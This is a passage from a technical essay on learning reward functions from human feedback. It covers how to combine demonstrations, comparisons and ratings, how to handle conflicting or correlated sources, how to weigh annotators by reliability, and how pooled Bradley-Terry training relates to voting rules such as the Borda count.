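When the total amount of feedback is held equal, using all four types no longer has an advantage in the grid worlds, so much of the gain in the main experiment probably came from having more feedback. The results are noisy, with standard errors of about 12 points for all four types together in the first two grids. There is better evidence that feedback types complement each other in the cliff grid, where demonstrations and ratings together scored 99.1 with the same total, far above any single type.

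Maps of the learned rewards suggest why. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the demonstrated path but little information about the rest of the grid. Comparisons covered more of the grid but led to reward estimates that were too high in places the robot often passed through. Ratings identified the goal, and stops identified the dangerous areas.

The approximation seems to work well. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the sampling method from the previous section, did no better overall and took about 155 seconds per grid world, compared with under 5 for MAVRL. When Baur and colleagues changed the environments after learning, for example by making actions less reliable or lengthening one arm of the pendulum, rewards learned from all four types of feedback generally held up better than a policy that only imitated the demonstrations.

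They also made the simulated people much less reliable than the model assumed. In one test, the comparisons were nearly random, while the model assumed a fairly careful judge. Performance with all four types of feedback stayed at 90 or above in every grid world, but with comparisons alone it fell to between 20 and 47. Corrupting the ratings or the stops did similarly little damage to the combination. Corrupting the demonstration reduced the combination's performance much more, to 38 in the cliff grid and 50 in the sparse one. Random errors in 64 comparisons tend to cancel out, but there was only one demonstration, and the model treated it as reliable.

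### Training separate models and averaging them

The obvious alternative is to train one reward model for each feedback type and average their outputs. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) did this with six types: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of what is good or bad, and comparisons between such descriptions. In simulated running tasks, the average matched the best single type for the HalfCheetah robot, but for the Walker2d robot it did no better than the typical single type and sometimes did worse.

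One likely reason is that the models' outputs are on different scales, so a model trained to predict ratings from 1 to 10 can dominate a model trained on comparisons. An average also doesn't account for where each model is reliable. A model trained on stops may be reliable near the stairs but not in the kitchen. Metz and colleagues tried giving more weight to models with lower uncertainty, which should help if the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, but they suspect theirs were not.

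Metz and colleagues lost some information before the averaging by turning each demonstration into a comparison with random behaviour, which shows only that the demonstration was better than random. The likelihood for demonstrations retains more information because it uses every alternative action at every step.

Baur and colleagues directly compared joint learning with averaging. Averaging scored 94.1 in the sparse grid, 54.9 in the cliff grid, 47.3 in the trap grid and 59.9 on LunarLander. Joint learning from all four feedback types did better in each, by a small margin in the sparse grid and by larger margins in the other three.

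### What more feedback cannot settle

If two reward functions give every possible piece of feedback the same probability, no feedback can change how likely the robot considers one relative to the other. The reward function is then what statisticians call partially identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data leave several possibilities. Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions can be distinguished using each kind of feedback.

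Suppose the robot slides a cup towards the table, and the cup is equally likely to stop on the table or fall off. One reward function gives 1 point either way. Another gives 4 points if the cup stays on and −2 if it falls. Both average 1 point, so a person would slide the cup equally often under either, and demonstrations cannot distinguish them. If a new floor makes the cup fall 90% of the time, sliding is still worth 1 point under the first reward function but −1.4 under the second. Asking a person to compare a trajectory where the cup fell with one where it stayed on would distinguish the two reward functions.

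Other ambiguities remain even with both kinds of feedback. For example, if we ignore discounting, adding 5 points whenever the robot picks up the tea and subtracting 5 whenever it puts it down doesn't change the total for any complete trip that starts and ends empty-handed, or the robot's best action at any point. Neither demonstrations nor comparisons of complete trips can reveal such a change, although comparisons of partial trips can. This ambiguity is harmless if the robot only needs a good policy. A more serious problem is that neither demonstrations nor comparisons of complete trips reveal anything about places the robot can't reach during training.

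Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each can separate some reward functions that the other can't. However, they find that most sources leave similar ambiguity within one environment, and suggest collecting feedback in several environments instead. Their results also imply that unlimited noisy comparisons of complete trajectories reveal everything that noisy demonstrations could. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves a related result for feedback without errors. That result holds because demonstrations compare only trajectories with the same starting point, while comparisons can involve any two.

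Real feedback is limited, so demonstrations can still be worth having. One demonstration implicitly compares a route with every alternative, while a comparison ranks only two routes. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, it was best to ask for demonstrations first, then for comparisons once the robot needed to refine its estimate.

### How much to trust each kind of feedback

The rationality coefficient, b, replaces a hand-set weight. Suppose route A scores 1 point higher than route B under the rug hypothesis and 1 point lower under the speed hypothesis. If the owner picks A, the odds in favour of the rug hypothesis rise by a factor of exp(b), which is 2.7 if b is 1 and 148 if b is 5. One choice at a b of 5 therefore counts as much as five choices at a b of 1.

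If her true coefficient is 1, she picks the wrong route 27% of the time. A robot that assumes 5 treats each mistake as 148-to-1 evidence against her true reward function, which a few honest demonstrations may not outweigh. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises. Assuming too low a value is safer, and they recommend guessing low when in doubt. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function has the highest likelihood whatever coefficient the robot assumes, and a low one only makes the robot less sure of it.

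A better option is to measure b. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people known reward functions, collected a little feedback on each, and chose the b that fitted it best. This also helped when the simulated people had some systematic biases, such as shortsightedness, but not when they were too optimistic about how events would turn out. They then tested seven people on a grid world where the controls were made slippery for demonstrations. Fitting b improved learning from the demonstrations and made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request.

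The best type of feedback to request also depends on the coefficient b. In their simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback from a very rational person, but comparisons were more informative from an erratic one, even when b was the same for both types of feedback. An erratic person picks a demonstration almost at random from a huge set, most of which reveals little, whereas the robot can choose the two options in a comparison so that either answer is useful. The order suggested by Jeon and colleagues' results, starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons, is therefore not always best.

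### When one tired person supplies everything

Jeon and colleagues point out that the independence assumption fails when the person can choose which kind of feedback to give. If the owner could have nudged the robot onto a better path but switched it off instead, she probably thought no nudge would have been good enough. They therefore add a likelihood for the choice of feedback type. In their simulations, the robot learned more this way, but it did worse if the person had picked the type at random.

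A shared cause is harder to notice. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) lists mood, motivation and fatigue among the influences on people who label data. Suppose the robot's owner is equally likely to be alert or tired on the day she trains it. When she is alert, 90% of her feedback reflects what she cares about. When she is tired, she wants the session to end, and 90% of her feedback favours speed, whatever she cares about. She gives a demonstration, a comparison and a rating, and all three favour speed.

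If she cares about speed, the probability that all three pieces of feedback favour speed is 0.9³, or 0.73. If she cares about the rug, it is ½ × 0.1³ + ½ × 0.9³, or 0.37. Starting from equal odds, the robot should therefore be 67% confident that she cares about speed. A robot that treats the three pieces as independent uses 0.9 for each if she cares about speed and an average of 0.5 if she cares about the rug, and reaches 85%. More feedback from the same day makes this error worse. If nine tenths of that feedback favours speed, the correct confidence stays at about 67%, while the robot that assumes independence becomes practically certain. Using different kinds of feedback doesn't help, because they all come from the same tired person.

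Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about the people who compare chatbots' answers. The effects of raters' moods average out over many labels if the moods vary independently around a stable judgment, but a bias remains if working conditions push many raters in the same direction for a long time. A reward model can then learn that bias. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not yet measured the effect. Baur and colleagues' experiments don't show how large the problem is either, because Baur and colleagues simulated each type of feedback separately.

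The same difficulty arises within a single demonstration. The usual likelihood treats a person's errors at each step as independent, but someone who habitually keeps to the left will do so fifty times in a row. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) therefore puts a probability distribution over the person's whole policy and updates it as she acts, so that repeated actions count as evidence about her habits. A robot could handle tiredness in the same way, by inferring how tired its owner is along with her reward function. It would still need feedback from more than one day to tell whether she prefers speed or was hurrying because she was tired.

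## Two sources that contradict each other about what a person wants

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies two confident sources that contradict each other, unlike the tired owner's feedback, which is misleading but consistent. For example, Alice says she wants healthy avocado toast, but she almost always eats cake. She may say "toast" only to impress her friends, or she may really want to eat healthily and give in to cake in weak moments. Either way, at least one likelihood is misspecified, meaning that it differs from the process that produced the feedback.

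### How multiplying hides the contradiction

Suppose Alice's robot considers three possible favourites, equally likely at first, and multiplies the likelihoods.

| Favourite | Probability of her words | Probability of her choices | Product | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.9 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 | 5% |
| Cake | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 45% |
| Pasta | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 50% |

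Every product is tiny, so the robot should suspect that something is wrong with its assumptions. Rescaling the products hides how small they are and leaves pasta as the most probable answer, although nothing Alice said or did points to pasta. As with the two doctors' diagnoses, the result also depends heavily on very small probabilities. If a cake lover would ask for toast one time in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the probability of cake rises to 89%. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect "garbage after normalization" in such cases.

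The same thing happens when the unknown is a number. Let θ be the number of points by which Alice prefers toast to cake. Her words suggest the value a and her choices suggest b, and the robot assumes that each equals θ plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a variance of 1. The product of the likelihoods is then proportional to

exp(−(θ − a)²/2) × exp(−(θ − b)²/2) = exp(−(θ − m)²) × exp(−(a − b)²/4)

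where m is the average of a and b. With a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve centred on m with a variance of one half. The disagreement appears only in exp(−(a − b)²/4), which is the same for every θ, so rescaling removes it. If a is 5 and b is −5, the robot concludes that Alice hardly cares which she gets, and it is as sure of this as if both sources had said 0. It gives odds of about 65 million to one against either source being right to within a point.

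A heavy-tailed likelihood allows for large errors. One example is the Cauchy distribution, which replaces exp(−(θ − a)²/2) with 1/(1 + (θ − a)²).

| Gap between the sources | Standard deviation of the posterior, Gaussian | Standard deviation of the posterior, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 5.1 |

With the Cauchy, uncertainty grows as the two sources move further apart. Once the gap between them exceeds 2, the posterior has two peaks. At a gap of 10, the peaks are close to 5 and −5, and each is nearly seven times as high as the dip between them. If a third source also gives 5, the peak near −5 shrinks to roughly a hundredth the height of the other, whereas the Gaussian posterior moves to 1.7, the new average.

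Statisticians call this conflict resolution. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, adds that a heavy-tailed model should give similar answers to a light-tailed one when the sources agree. The Cauchy posterior is somewhat wider even then. An outlying source also always keeps a trace of influence on it, however far away the source lies. *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression* (2022) proves this for regression with the Student-t family, which includes the Cauchy.

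### Treating a reward function as evidence

The two sources in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' problem are reward functions, one learned from Alice's words and the other from her behaviour. To treat a reward function as evidence, they start from inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced in a 2017 paper of the same name.

Suppose an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with only grass and dirt, and then the robot meets lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she probably wrote a reward that produces good behaviour on the test maps:

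p(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(b × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

Here b is the rationality coefficient from the previous section. To turn this into a probability, the robot must sum over every reward she could have written and solve a new planning problem for each one. The robot can approximate this with less computation by inferring a reward as if she had given b demonstrations of the behaviour.

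There was no lava on the training maps, so her written reward is equally likely whether or not she wants the robot to avoid lava. The robot's belief about lava therefore stays at its prior. The robot then samples many possible true rewards and picks the route with the best worst case across them. In simulations, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when it had no direct indicator for lava. But it also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold.

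In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) multiply several likelihoods of this kind. A designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the robot infers one reward that explains them all. In two user studies, writing separate rewards took people 51% less time on average than writing a single reward for all the environments, and the robot lost 70% less reward in new environments. Multiplying makes sense here even if the written rewards differ, because each one is evidence only about good behaviour in its own environment. That reason doesn't apply to Alice, whose words and choices disagree about the same kitchen.

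### Mixing behaviour

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), doesn't multiply the two likelihoods. It assumes that each input reward produces good behaviour for some task, and looks for rewards that would produce behaviour in between:

1. Draw a share q between 0 and 1 at random.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each one follows the toast reward with probability q and the cake reward otherwise, using a policy from the soft Bellman equations.
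3. Find the single reward that best explains the whole set, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.
4. Repeat with new values of q. The rewards found in this way are samples from the combined distribution.

Every reward here is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of cakes and the number of pieces of toast. The inverse reinforcement learning step finds a reward whose policy produces the same average feature counts as the simulated set. Those counts are a weighted average of the counts that the two input rewards produce. This is the method's main theorem:

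counts(sampled reward) = q × counts(toast reward) + (1 − q) × counts(cake reward)

Strictly, this requires sets large enough for chance variation to average out.

The worst-case guarantee follows because Alice's true reward is also a weighted sum of the counts. If following the cake reward is really worth 10 to her and following the toast reward is worth 4, then following any reward that MIRD samples is worth between 4 and 10, so the robot can't do worse than it would by trusting the worse source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues regard this as the best possible bound. But it guarantees little if both sources are bad, and it applies only in the environment where the robot ran the simulations.

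### Four things to want from a combination

Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that the robot will act while still unsure and learn more later. They propose four properties that the distribution it uses should have.

One requirement is that the distribution be robust to corrupted weights, because a source may be right about some features and wrong about others. If one reward gives cake 3 points and toast 0, and the other gives cake 0 and toast 3, the distribution should include all four mixes of these weights, including the one where both foods are worth 0.

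Another is to include intermediate trade-offs. Suppose an assistant is booking Alice a flight, and the options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she usually buys cheap ones. The $6 flight is best if an hour of her time is worth between $1.33 and $3, so the assistant should consider that possibility and ask her.

MIRD can infer a badly wrong reward here. If half of the simulated trips take the $1 flight and half take the $9 flight, the trips average $5 and 5 hours. To match those averages, the inferred reward has to make both middle flights unlikely. With only price and duration as features, it can do this only by favouring flights that cost more and take longer. The guarantee still holds for these four flights, but on another route the assistant might book a $20 flight that takes 20 hours.

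The combination should also be informative, meaning that if both input rewards lead to the same behaviour, the combined rewards should too. The strong version applies this to each feature separately, so if both inputs lead a robot to wash dishes with soap, it never needs to ask about soap. The medium version applies only when the inputs lead to the same behaviour on every feature, and the weak version only when every mix of their weights also leads to that behaviour. Finally, the combination should be balanced, meaning that the behaviours favoured by the two inputs should be about equally common in the distribution.

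Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare MIRD with a variant, MIRD-IF, and five simpler methods.

| Method | What the distribution contains | Informative | Corrupted weights | Trade-offs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | One weighted sum of the inputs | Medium | No | No | No |
| Gaussian | A bell curve around the average | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| CC-in | Random weighted averages of the inputs | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
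| CC-indep | Random weighted averages of all the mixes | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Uniform points | Every mix, equally likely | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Rewards for behaviour between the inputs' | Strong | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | The same, starting from all the mixes | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The additive method sums the two rewards. Shah, Krasheninnikov and others used it in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), where they tuned the weight by hand and acknowledged that the two rewards would conflict.

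### The cooking tests

Krasheninnikov and colleagues built a small grid-world kitchen to compare the methods. A robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it can't undo any of these steps. The robot pursues the combined reward but avoids actions that would make it much harder to satisfy other rewards in the distribution, so it can stop halfway when the next step is unclear.

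In one setting, the first input reward gives cake 3 points, toast 0 and pasta 1, and the second gives cake 0, toast 3 and pasta 1. If both 3s might be mistakes, pasta could be the best dish, so the robot should save the flour. But neither input would lead it to make pasta, so under the strong version of informativeness it should make dough. MIRD and CC-in made dough, the additive method went on to make cake or toast, and the other four methods saved the flour. The right behaviour depends on how the sources went wrong, which can't be determined from the rewards alone.

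The Gaussian method saved the flour partly because the numbers were small. If the 3s had been 30s, it would have put cake and toast at about 15 each, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, and practically ruled out pasta.

The Gaussian method also failed when the sources agreed. One input gave cake 1 point, and the other, inferred from a cake already in the kitchen, gave it about 0.1. The Gaussian posterior was centred on 0.55, which left a 22% chance that Alice disliked cake, so the robot didn't bake one, although it did with every other method.

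In the test of balance, one input gave toast a reward of 1 and the other gave cake a reward between 0.01 and 0.7. The robot was supposed to make dough and wait. With the additive method, it always made toast. The toast reward overrode the weaker cake reward less often with MIRD and MIRD-IF than with the other methods, but the robot sometimes did nothing because the inferred rewards penalized dough.

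This evidence is thin because it comes from one grid world and five random seeds, with rewards that are linear in a handful of known features. Krasheninnikov and colleagues wrote most of the input rewards by hand, often to show the effect of a particular desideratum, and none of the conflicts came from a real person's feedback. They also didn't test whether intermediate trade-offs help a robot ask better questions.

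Later methods handle larger problems but don't really test contradiction. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes MIRD as computationally demanding and limited to linear rewards in small environments. The paper's method, LEOPARD, trains a neural network on comparisons and ranked demonstrations, and it beat two existing approaches in four simulated environments. But all the feedback came from one true reward, so the sources differed only by noise. *PRIMT* (2025) uses logical rules to model conflicts between kinds of feedback, and performance dropped sharply without the step that reconciles them. But its feedback comes from AI models, so the conflicts may be unlike Alice's.

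Baur and colleagues tested a product of four likelihoods. It usually still worked when they corrupted one source, but when they corrupted all four, its score fell from 100 to 43 in one grid and 50 in another. Their corruption was mostly extra noise, and corrupting one source still left the robot with three good ones. A robot that has only Alice's words and her choices has no majority to rely on when the two disagree.

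### Repairing the likelihoods

A common remedy for a misspecified likelihood is tempering, which raises it to a power below 1 so that it counts as less evidence. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, justify this by conditioning on the true data being close to the observed data, instead of equal to it. The result is approximately the usual posterior with n observations counted as only

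1/(1/n + 1/α)

where a smaller α allows for more corruption. In their coin-tossing example, allowing for errors of about two percentage points in the share of heads gives an α of 1,250. Ten thousand tosses then count as 1,111, and no number of tosses can count as more than 1,250. When the data came up heads 51% of the time, the ordinary posterior eventually rejected a fair coin, but the tempered one did not. At 56%, both rejected it. The cost is a needlessly vague posterior if the data were better than feared.

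Tempering doesn't help much with Alice. In the Gaussian example, raising each likelihood to the power 1/50 gives the posterior a standard deviation of 5, about the same as with Cauchy likelihoods at a gap of 10. But the posterior still has its only peak at 0, a value neither source indicates, and it would be just as wide if the sources agreed.

Choosing the power from data is also hard. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that the power hardly affects predictions in moderate to large samples, so looking for the one that predicts best doesn't work. They add that tempering can't correct the poor calibration that misspecification causes. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examines a proposal to choose the power by checking the fitted model's predictions against the data. In the standard Gaussian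 linear model, this check cannot distinguish one power from another.

Another remedy is to allow for the possibility that a source is broken. Suppose each of Alice's sources has a 10% chance of being broken, and a broken source gives a random number between −10 and 10. If her words indicate 5 and her choices indicate −5, the robot should assign a 47% probability to only her words working, 47% to only her choices working, and 5% to neither working. The chance that both are working is about one in three billion. This keeps both peaks and explains each one as the case where the other source is broken.

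The drawback is that someone has to supply the 10% figure. If her words instead have a 20% chance of being broken, the split changes to 29% for her words and 64% for her choices, and the conflict itself gives no way to correct a bad guess. The number of hypotheses can also grow exponentially. The corrupted-weights desideratum in effect allows each feature's weight to be broken separately, so if the sources disagree on 20 features, there are about a million possible mixes.

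A robot can also ask the person, but this takes up their time, and the answer may have its own errors. In a user study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) found that when people gave demonstrations focused on a feature the robot didn't understand, their behaviour on the other features became less constrained. Their demonstrations also varied more on the feature they focused on, with the standard deviation rising from 0.022 to 0.099 in one task.

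How the robot asks also matters. If Alice says "toast" to impress her friends, she will give the same answer when asked again in front of them, and the robot should not count it as new evidence. It could instead ask her in private, the evening before, to order the next day's food. If she chooses toast, temptation probably explains the cake. If she chooses cake, she was probably trying to impress her friends when she said "toast".

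## Annotators who differ in reliability or in values

Alice's words and choices contradicted each other, but they came from one person. Companies that train chatbots collect judgments from many people, called annotators, who often disagree. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B.

The annotators may all be judging the same fact, such as which answer is more accurate. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a vote for A multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a vote for B divides them by 1.5. A has 20 more votes than B, so the odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1.

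If the annotators are reporting their own tastes, we can estimate from the votes that about 60% of the population prefers A, give or take 5 percentage points, but there is no hidden truth to infer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats labels as random draws from the population's preferences in this way. With 1,000 annotators and the same split, the estimate would still be 60%, but more precise. On a factual question, the same increase in annotators would raise the odds above 10³⁵ to 1.

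### The same reward model either way

Bradley-Terry training treats these two cases the same way. In both, it gives A a reward log 1.5, or 0.41, higher than B's. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability and β is 1, the target distribution produces A 60% of the time, which matches the population. But a small β exaggerates the majority's preference. At 0.05, the target favours A by 3,300 to 1, whether the annotators differed in taste or some of them misjudged a fact.

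Asking everyone the same question again can help distinguish unreliable annotators from those with different values. Annotators who make independent errors 40% of the time would repeat their first answer only 52% of the time, while people with settled tastes would nearly always repeat it. Someone with a false belief would also repeat their answer, so it helps to show annotators the relevant evidence and see who changes their mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds a third possibility, that some annotators have no underlying preference. Their answers may look like errors, but averaging them would not reveal one.

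### Estimating who is reliable

Suppose three annotators vote on a question that has a right answer. Two who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. A majority vote would choose A, but B is four times as likely to be right, because the vote for B has odds of 9 and the votes for A have combined odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25.

Usually nobody knows the annotators' accuracy in advance. In 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate it without an answer key:

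1. Guess the right label for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. For each annotator, estimate how often they give each label when the right label is A, when it is B and when it is a tie. This table of probabilities is the annotator's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each right label, t.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

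p(t | labels) ∝ p(t) × product over annotators of p(their label | t)

An annotator who often agrees with the others gets a high estimated accuracy, so their votes count for more. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also describes an extension called GLAD, in which the probability of a correct label is 1/(1 + exp(−ability × easiness)). On a very hard item, where easiness is close to zero, even a skilled annotator is right only about half the time.

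These methods can go badly wrong when annotators disagree about values. Suppose every comparison pairs a brief answer with a detailed one, and 60 annotators always prefer the brief answer while 40 always prefer the detailed one. Starting from the majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method estimates that the 60 are always right and the 40 are always wrong. Reversing the votes of someone who is always wrong gives the right answer every time, so the method then counts the minority's votes as evidence for the brief answers. The opposite estimate, that the 40 are always right, would fit the labels equally well. The method arrives at the first only because of its starting point.

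Another approach gives each annotator a separate rationality coefficient, the b from the section on feedback types. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses such a coefficient to represent how committed an annotator is. If the coefficient can't be negative, the best fit gives the 40 annotators who prefer detail a coefficient of 0. This ignores their votes, which is better than reversing them.

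Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use Dawid and Skene's method to prepare data for training chatbots. They assume that each comparison has a "latent true preference", although they describe it as a statistical summary and not an objectively correct answer. They drop comparisons that the method classifies as ties, and give less weight to those on which reliable annotators disagree. An evenly split comparison still keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

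They tested this on 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversation, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%.

Part of this improvement probably came from discarding unclear comparisons. The method classified 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every vote counted equally. Removing just the comparisons annotators felt least confident about achieved about half of the gain on Arena-Hard and a fifth of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. Huang and colleagues also report gains on a second dataset, but it doesn't identify its annotators, so they treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one person. Those gains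 are therefore hard to attribute to knowing which annotators were reliable.

### When a less rational teacher is worth asking

If we already know how reliable people are, we can choose whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that is given each teacher's rationality coefficient. For each question, the learner calculates how accurate its beliefs would be after each answer a teacher might give, then asks the teacher whose answer is expected to make those beliefs most accurate.

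A learner can sometimes learn more from a less rational teacher. Suppose the learner knows that A is better than B, but the gap is equally likely to be 0.5 points or 3. A teacher with a b of 10 will choose A more than 99% of the time in either case, so the learner learns almost nothing about the gap by asking her. A teacher with a b of 1 will choose B by mistake 38% of the time if the gap is small and 5% of the time if it is large. If he chooses B, the learner's belief in the small gap rises from 50% to 89%.

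Barnett and colleagues tested the method on simulated restaurant recommendations, with 21 teachers whose rationality coefficients ranged from 0 to 4. Across 100 questions, the method learned people's tastes more accurately than always asking the most rational teacher or choosing one at random. On average, it started with highly rational teachers, who quickly showed which restaurants were better, and then moved to less rational ones to learn how much better those restaurants were.

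All the teachers in this experiment shared the same reward function. If some of them really liked spicy food and others really disliked it, the learner would treat their disagreement as mistakes and conclude that spiciness hardly mattered to anyone. Barnett and colleagues leave teachers with different tastes to future work.

### How pooled training becomes an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's identity. They prove that pooling everyone's comparisons in a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative.

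The proof is short. Training raises or lowers the reward r(y) of each answer until its average predicted win rate matches its average observed win rate:

average over z of 1/(1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))) = average over z of p(y beats z)

The right side is the Borda count. The left side increases with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward. This assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model that can score every answer independently. A real network's scores depend on shared parameters, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof that such a restricted model can rank answer B above answer A even when every annotator prefers A.

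In the next example, the 100 annotators judge three answers and always choose the one with the higher utility, meaning the one they personally value more.

| Answer | Utility to 60 annotators | Utility to 40 annotators | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 20% |

A has more than twice the average utility of B, and a majority prefers A to either alternative, which makes it a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to choose such an option. In this example, the fitted Bradley-Terry model scores B about 0.3 points higher than A, because everyone prefers B to C while 40 annotators rank A last.

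The result also depends on which answers the engineers include. Without C, A would win. With two extra paraphrases of C, B's Borda count would rise to 85%, while A's would stay at 60%. If the engineers first replaced the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, A would win again, because training would then rank answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can influence the result too. If the 60 falsely said they preferred C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win.

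A Borda count ignores how strongly people feel because it replaces an answer's utility to each person with the share of alternatives that person likes less. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose including the information lowers utility by 1 point for each of 80 richer students and raises it by 20 points for each of 20 poorer ones. Average utility would rise by 3.2 points, but pooled training would give including the information a reward 1.4 points lower than leaving it out.

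Pooled training provably ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. In general, however, no method can recover that ranking from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Asking each person more than one question can help. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, one comparison per annotator can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views, but two can under some conditions.

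The same survey also describes Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority of comparisons. In the example, it would always choose A. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and all annotators have a large rationality coefficient b, the best possible average utility is, in the worst case, about b/2 times what this method achieves. No method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a smaller ratio. For pooled Bradley-Terry training without a KL penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about b.

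Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in learned reward for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% for the two sets combined. The method therefore detected the hidden context (which quality each annotator was judging) without being given that information. However, a wide distribution doesn't show whether annotators were careless or had different aims, so someone still has to read the answers to find out.

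### The sum, the Nash product and the worst off

Even if we knew everyone's utilities, we would still have to decide how to combine them. Multiplying exponentiated utilities ranks answers by total utility, just as multiplying exponentiated rewards ranks them by total reward. John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. He proved that if individuals and the group all follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

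The Nash product multiplies the utilities themselves, u₁ × u₂, with each measured relative to what that person would have without an agreement. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, we can treat each as the probability that a person is satisfied, and the product is the probability that everyone is satisfied, assuming independence. Adding utilities also amounts to multiplying likelihoods, but those likelihoods are exponential in utility, while the Nash product's are linear.

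Maximin chooses the answer whose worst-off person has the highest utility. It scores each answer only by the lowest utility anyone gets from it, so it is neither a sum nor a product of everyone's utilities.

In this example, the three rules choose three different answers. The geometric mean is the 100th root of the product of all 100 utilities, so it ranks answers in the same order as the Nash product.

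| Answer | Utility to 60 annotators | Utility to 40 annotators | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 10 | 1 | **6.4** | 3.98 | 1 |
| Balanced | 7 | 3 | 5.4 | **4.99** | 3 |
| Detailed | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.00 | **4** |

Each rule requires a different kind of comparison between people. We can see this by changing how we measure the 40 annotators' utilities without changing what they prefer.

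| Rule | Original choice | After tripling the 40's utilities | After adding 5 to the 40's utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Brief | Balanced | Brief |
| Nash product | Balanced | Balanced | Brief |
| Maximin | Detailed | Balanced | Balanced |

Summing utilities requires a unit that means the same for everyone, but each person's zero doesn't matter. The Nash product needs a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit, because tripling one person's utilities triples the product for every option and leaves the ranking unchanged. Maximin requires utility levels that can be compared across people, because it depends on who is worse off. Bradley-Terry comparisons provide neither a meaningful zero nor a shared unit, so they don't justify any of the three rules without further assumptions.

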